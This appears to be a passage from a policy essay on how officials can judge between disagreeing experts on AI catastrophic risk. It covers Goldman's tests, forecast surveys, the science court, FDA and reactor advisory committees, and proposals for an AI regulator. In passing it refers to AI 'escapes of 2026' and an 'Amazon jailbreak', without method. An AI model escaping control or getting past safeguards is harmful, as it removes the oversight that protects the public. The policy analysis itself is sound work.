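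Confidence is a poor sign of expertise. Collins and Evans observe that scientists just outside a field are often surer of its conclusions than the specialists are, because they learn those conclusions from simplified accounts. Politicians usually have to decide before a scientific consensus forms.

It is also unclear whether anyone has contributory expertise in predicting an AI catastrophe. Goldman (2001), a philosopher, says in *Experts* that an expert must know a substantial body of truths about a subject, and that knowing slightly more than a badly misinformed public is not enough. Nobody can show that they meet this standard for the probability of extinction. Goldman also allows a weaker sense of the word, in which an expert knows the existing evidence and the main opinions about it. Many people who study AI risk are experts in that sense, including some who contradict each other.

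### Five tests for choosing between experts

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when experts disagree:

1. the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other;
2. how many other experts agree with each side;
3. what other experts think of the two, including their qualifications;
4. their interests and biases;
5. their record of being right.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is unusually good at biology, and an official with no scientific training must decide whether to allow it. Ellis, who runs the developer's biology tests, says the model is safe. Novak, a university virologist who spent a month testing it, says it could help an amateur make a dangerous virus.

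Ellis argues that the model only repeats what textbooks contain. Novak replies that beginners who used the model repaired a failed laboratory procedure more often than beginners with only textbooks. Ellis restates the original argument without answering this. An official who cannot check the biology can still see that Ellis left the objection unanswered. Goldman accepts this as an indirect sign of who knows more, but warns that a quick, polished speaker may just be a practised debater.

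Thirty scientists have signed a letter supporting Ellis, and only four support Novak. But the thirty relied on Ellis's results, while the four repeated Novak's trial in their own laboratories. Goldman compares people in the first position to the followers of a guru, who believe whatever the guru believes, so counting them proves little. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea, but rejects the general principle that opinions add nothing unless they are independent. A scientist who examined Ellis's methods carefully before signing would add some support. The official should still give more weight to the four who repeated the trial.

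The official cannot rank the two experts by their qualifications, because Novak has a doctorate in virology and Ellis has one in machine learning, so each knows more about a different part of the question. The official can assess their interests more easily. Ellis owns shares in the developer, and Novak's laboratory gets money from a charity that campaigns about AI risk. Johnson's proposal that judges examine the people behind a safety assurance relies on the same sort of evidence.

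The official is left to judge them by their records. Ellis has called three earlier models safe and none of them caused a disaster, but this is weak evidence, because even if each release had carried a 1 per cent chance of disaster, there would have been a 97 per cent chance of none. The official would learn more from predictions about smaller matters. If Ellis had said that outsiders would need months to break the last model's safeguards, and they needed two days, the official would have good reason to doubt Ellis's judgement.

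On this evidence, the official should trust Novak more on whether the model helps beginners. The official cannot learn from the tests how likely any beginner is to attack people, which neither expert is specially qualified to judge, or whether the model's benefits would justify the danger. The official also needed to understand a little biology to see that Novak had answered Ellis's point. Goldman's tests therefore work best for someone who already has some interactional expertise, which is a reason to give the official trained staff.

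### How far the forecasts differ

Real experts disagree about the risk of AI catastrophe much more than Ellis and Novak do. Their estimates also depend on which outcome they are asked about and on the exact question.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, in a 2023 survey of 2,778 people | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 5 per cent, or 10 per cent with different wording |
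| AI specialists in a 2022 forecasting tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3 per cent |
| Superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38 per cent |
| Eleven forecasters and experts worried about AI, in a 2023 study | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 20 per cent |
| Eleven sceptics in the same study | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12 per cent |

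All these estimates predate the escapes of 2026, and some of the people who gave them may have changed their minds. But Hubinger's high estimate and Sacks's "hoax" remark both date from September 2026, so the range of opinion has not obviously narrowed.

Discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two sides. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran both the tournament and the smaller study, had the study's 22 participants spend about eight weeks reading and questioning one another's arguments. The table shows their final estimates, which still differ by a factor of about 170, compared with the thousandfold gap Feynman found at NASA.

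Track records have not settled the matter either. In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term predictions and found that the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate overall, with no clear link between forecasters' accuracy and how dangerous they thought AI was. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The specialists had given an 8.6 per cent chance, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI reached that standard in July 2025.

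Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist, wrote in 1972 that science cannot answer some questions that sound scientific, and he called these questions *trans-scientific*. He gave the example of whether a very small dose of radiation slightly increases mutations in mice. An experiment large enough to find out would need about eight billion mice. The chance that AI will cause human extinction is probably a question of this kind, at least for now, and a forum that waits for experts to agree on it may wait indefinitely.

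### Three questions inside one claim

When a developer says that a model is safe to release, it is answering three narrow questions, each of which suits a different forum. A forum therefore seldom has to judge the overall probability of extinction.

| Question | What a forum needs to answer it | Best-suited forum |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | The model, the developer's test results and people who can design further tests | Independent or government evaluators with a right of access |
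| How likely is serious harm? | Knowledge of attackers, defences and past incidents, as well as of the model | A public agency that hears several kinds of expert and publishes a range |
| How much risk is acceptable? | A mandate from people who would bear the risk | An elected legislature |

The developer should supply much of the evidence for the first two answers but should not be their only judge. A court can check whether everyone followed the rules, but it has no particular advantage in judging any of the three answers.

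Once a legislature has decided how much risk is acceptable, experts may not need to agree on how large the risk is. Suppose it decides that no model may carry more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing a million people. One group of experts puts a new model's risk at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 50,000. The estimates differ by a factor of 50, but both are above the limit, so a regulator can refuse the release without deciding which group is right.

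If the second group had said 1 in a million, the estimates would fall on opposite sides of the limit. The result would depend on who had the burden of proof, as it did for Thiokol's engineers. A legislature could settle that beforehand too, by stating whether the developer must show that a model is safe or the agency must show that it is dangerous. It would also need to weigh the harm from delay, because a rule that resolves every doubt against the developer could block a model that would have saved many lives.

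### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial laboratory, suggested in 1967 that governments should separate technical questions from political ones. Under his idea, which became known as the *science court*, opposing experts would argue in public before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields who had no stake in the answer. In 1976 a task force advising President Ford's White House worked out a procedure. Each side would list the facts it believed it could prove, and the other side would accept or challenge each one. The panel would rule on the facts still in dispute and leave the choice of policy to elected politicians.

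The government never held a science court. Critics said that facts and values were too closely connected for a panel to rule on one without the other. They also feared that courtroom tactics would push scientists into extreme positions, and that the public would treat a provisional finding as final.

An attempt in Minnesota also failed. In 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich offered a science court to farmers fighting a high-voltage power line, but the farmers and the power companies could not agree on what it should decide, and it never met. Besides worrying about health, the farmers objected to losing land and doubted that anyone needed the line, so a ruling on its health effects would have left much of the dispute unresolved.

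A science court on AI would also need the power to obtain evidence, since nobody can challenge a test they have not seen. But the first step of the 1976 procedure would be useful even without a court. In June 2026, Anthropic and the Commerce Department could have exchanged lists of what each thought the Amazon jailbreak proved. They might have found that they agreed about what had happened but disagreed about how much danger to tolerate.

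### Committees for drugs and reactors

Advisory committees have lasted much longer than the science court, partly because they advise an official who has to make a decision anyway. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is unsure about a new drug, it can consult a committee of outside doctors, statisticians and other specialists. The committee usually hears the manufacturer, the FDA's reviewers and members of the public in an open meeting, and then votes. The vote does not bind the FDA, which went against its committees after about 22 per cent of the meetings held between 2008 and 2015, usually taking the stricter position.

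In November 2020, none of the 11 members of an FDA advisory committee accepted a key trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab as primary evidence that it worked. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three members resigned. Because the committee had voted in public, anyone could see that the FDA had departed from its advice and ask why. The public has no comparable record of what OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises or whether the company follows it.

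The history of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards shows why publication needs to be compulsory. In 1956 the committee warned the US Atomic Energy Commission that there was too little information to be sure that Fermi 1, an experimental reactor planned for a site near Detroit, would be safe for the public. The commission, which was responsible for promoting nuclear power as well as regulating it, withheld the warning from the public and allowed construction to begin. In 1957 Congress responded by establishing the committee in law and requiring it to report publicly on applications for reactor licences. Part of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

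A committee on frontier AI would need legal protection like the reactor committee's, though that protection has limits. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to cut the reactor committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law required. The EU's scientific panel is the nearest equivalent for AI, but it raises alerts about particular models and does not review every one.

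These committees also have better evidence. A drug committee can examine trials on thousands of patients, and reactor engineers can test pumps and valves and calculate how their failures might combine. A committee of AI specialists could tell an official that the evidence for a model's safety was weak, but it could not supply the methods needed to produce better evidence.

### Proposals for an expert agency

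In December 2026 Ramzanali and Lenhart called on Congress to create an expert agency with its own authority to enforce safety testing and transparency, promote competition and protect personal data. They argue that the government has built up "regulatory debt" by applying laws written for other purposes, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic, and that each improvised solution makes the next problem harder to solve.

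Some developers prefer a body closer to the industry. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US stockbrokers. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that any national AI regulator would be a mistake.

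An industry body could probably recruit specialists more easily than a government department, and its members would have less reason to fear losing trade secrets to politicians. But its right to judge would be weak, because companies would have delegated the power to it. Under the delegation model it would answer to those companies, and the people at risk would have no part in the delegation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA, and Ramzanali and Lenhart note that federal courts have tied FINRA's legitimacy to that supervision. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even under the SEC's supervision.

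A public agency would get its authority from Congress, so it would answer Finer's argument better. It could also satisfy much of Friedrich's if the law required it to employ specialists, consult an outside committee and publish its reasons. Hiring would be difficult, as the European AI Office has found. After the Supreme Court's June ruling, a president could also probably dismiss leaders who made unwelcome decisions. Published reasons and an outside committee would make such interference easier to detect, but would not prevent it.

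The agency's other duties also affect how well it can judge catastrophic risk. Ramzanali and Lenhart want an agency with broad duties because AI depends on the data, cloud computing and app stores of companies that Congress never properly regulated. That is a good reason to coordinate the rules, but an agency busy with complaints about app stores could neglect an unlikely catastrophe. It would be worse to make the agency responsible for the industry's success, as the Atomic Energy Commission was for nuclear power. CAISI already has a milder form of this conflict because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business.

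### Whether facts and values can be separated

All these arrangements assume that experts can answer the factual questions and leave the political one to others. Critics' objection to the science court applies here too. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements even when they only report a finding, because they must decide how much evidence is enough to accept a conclusion, and that depends on how bad it would be to get it wrong.

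Suppose that in Novak's trial 12 of 20 beginners succeeded with the model's help, against 6 of 20 with textbooks. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least this large in about 1 in 18 trials. Scientists often require that probability to be below 1 in 20 before they report an effect, so by that convention Novak would have no effect to report. The convention protects journals against false discoveries. An official trying to prevent an epidemic might reasonably act on much weaker evidence, while one deciding whether to withhold a useful medical tool might want stronger evidence.

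Novak can reduce the problem by reporting the results and the odds and letting the agency choose the cut-off, under whatever standard of proof the legislature has set. But Novak had already decided who counted as a beginner, which procedure to use and how long to allow, and different choices might have changed the result. An agency could require evaluators to publish such choices before a test, so that other experts and the public could object.

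Rudner's argument is a stronger objection to a science court, whose judges would have claimed to rule on facts alone, than to an agency that admits where its experts used their own judgement. Collins and Evans concede that categories like theirs have unclear boundaries, but think people can still use them. Whether or not the law divides the work, someone has to choose the cut-off and design the test, and at present that is usually the developer.
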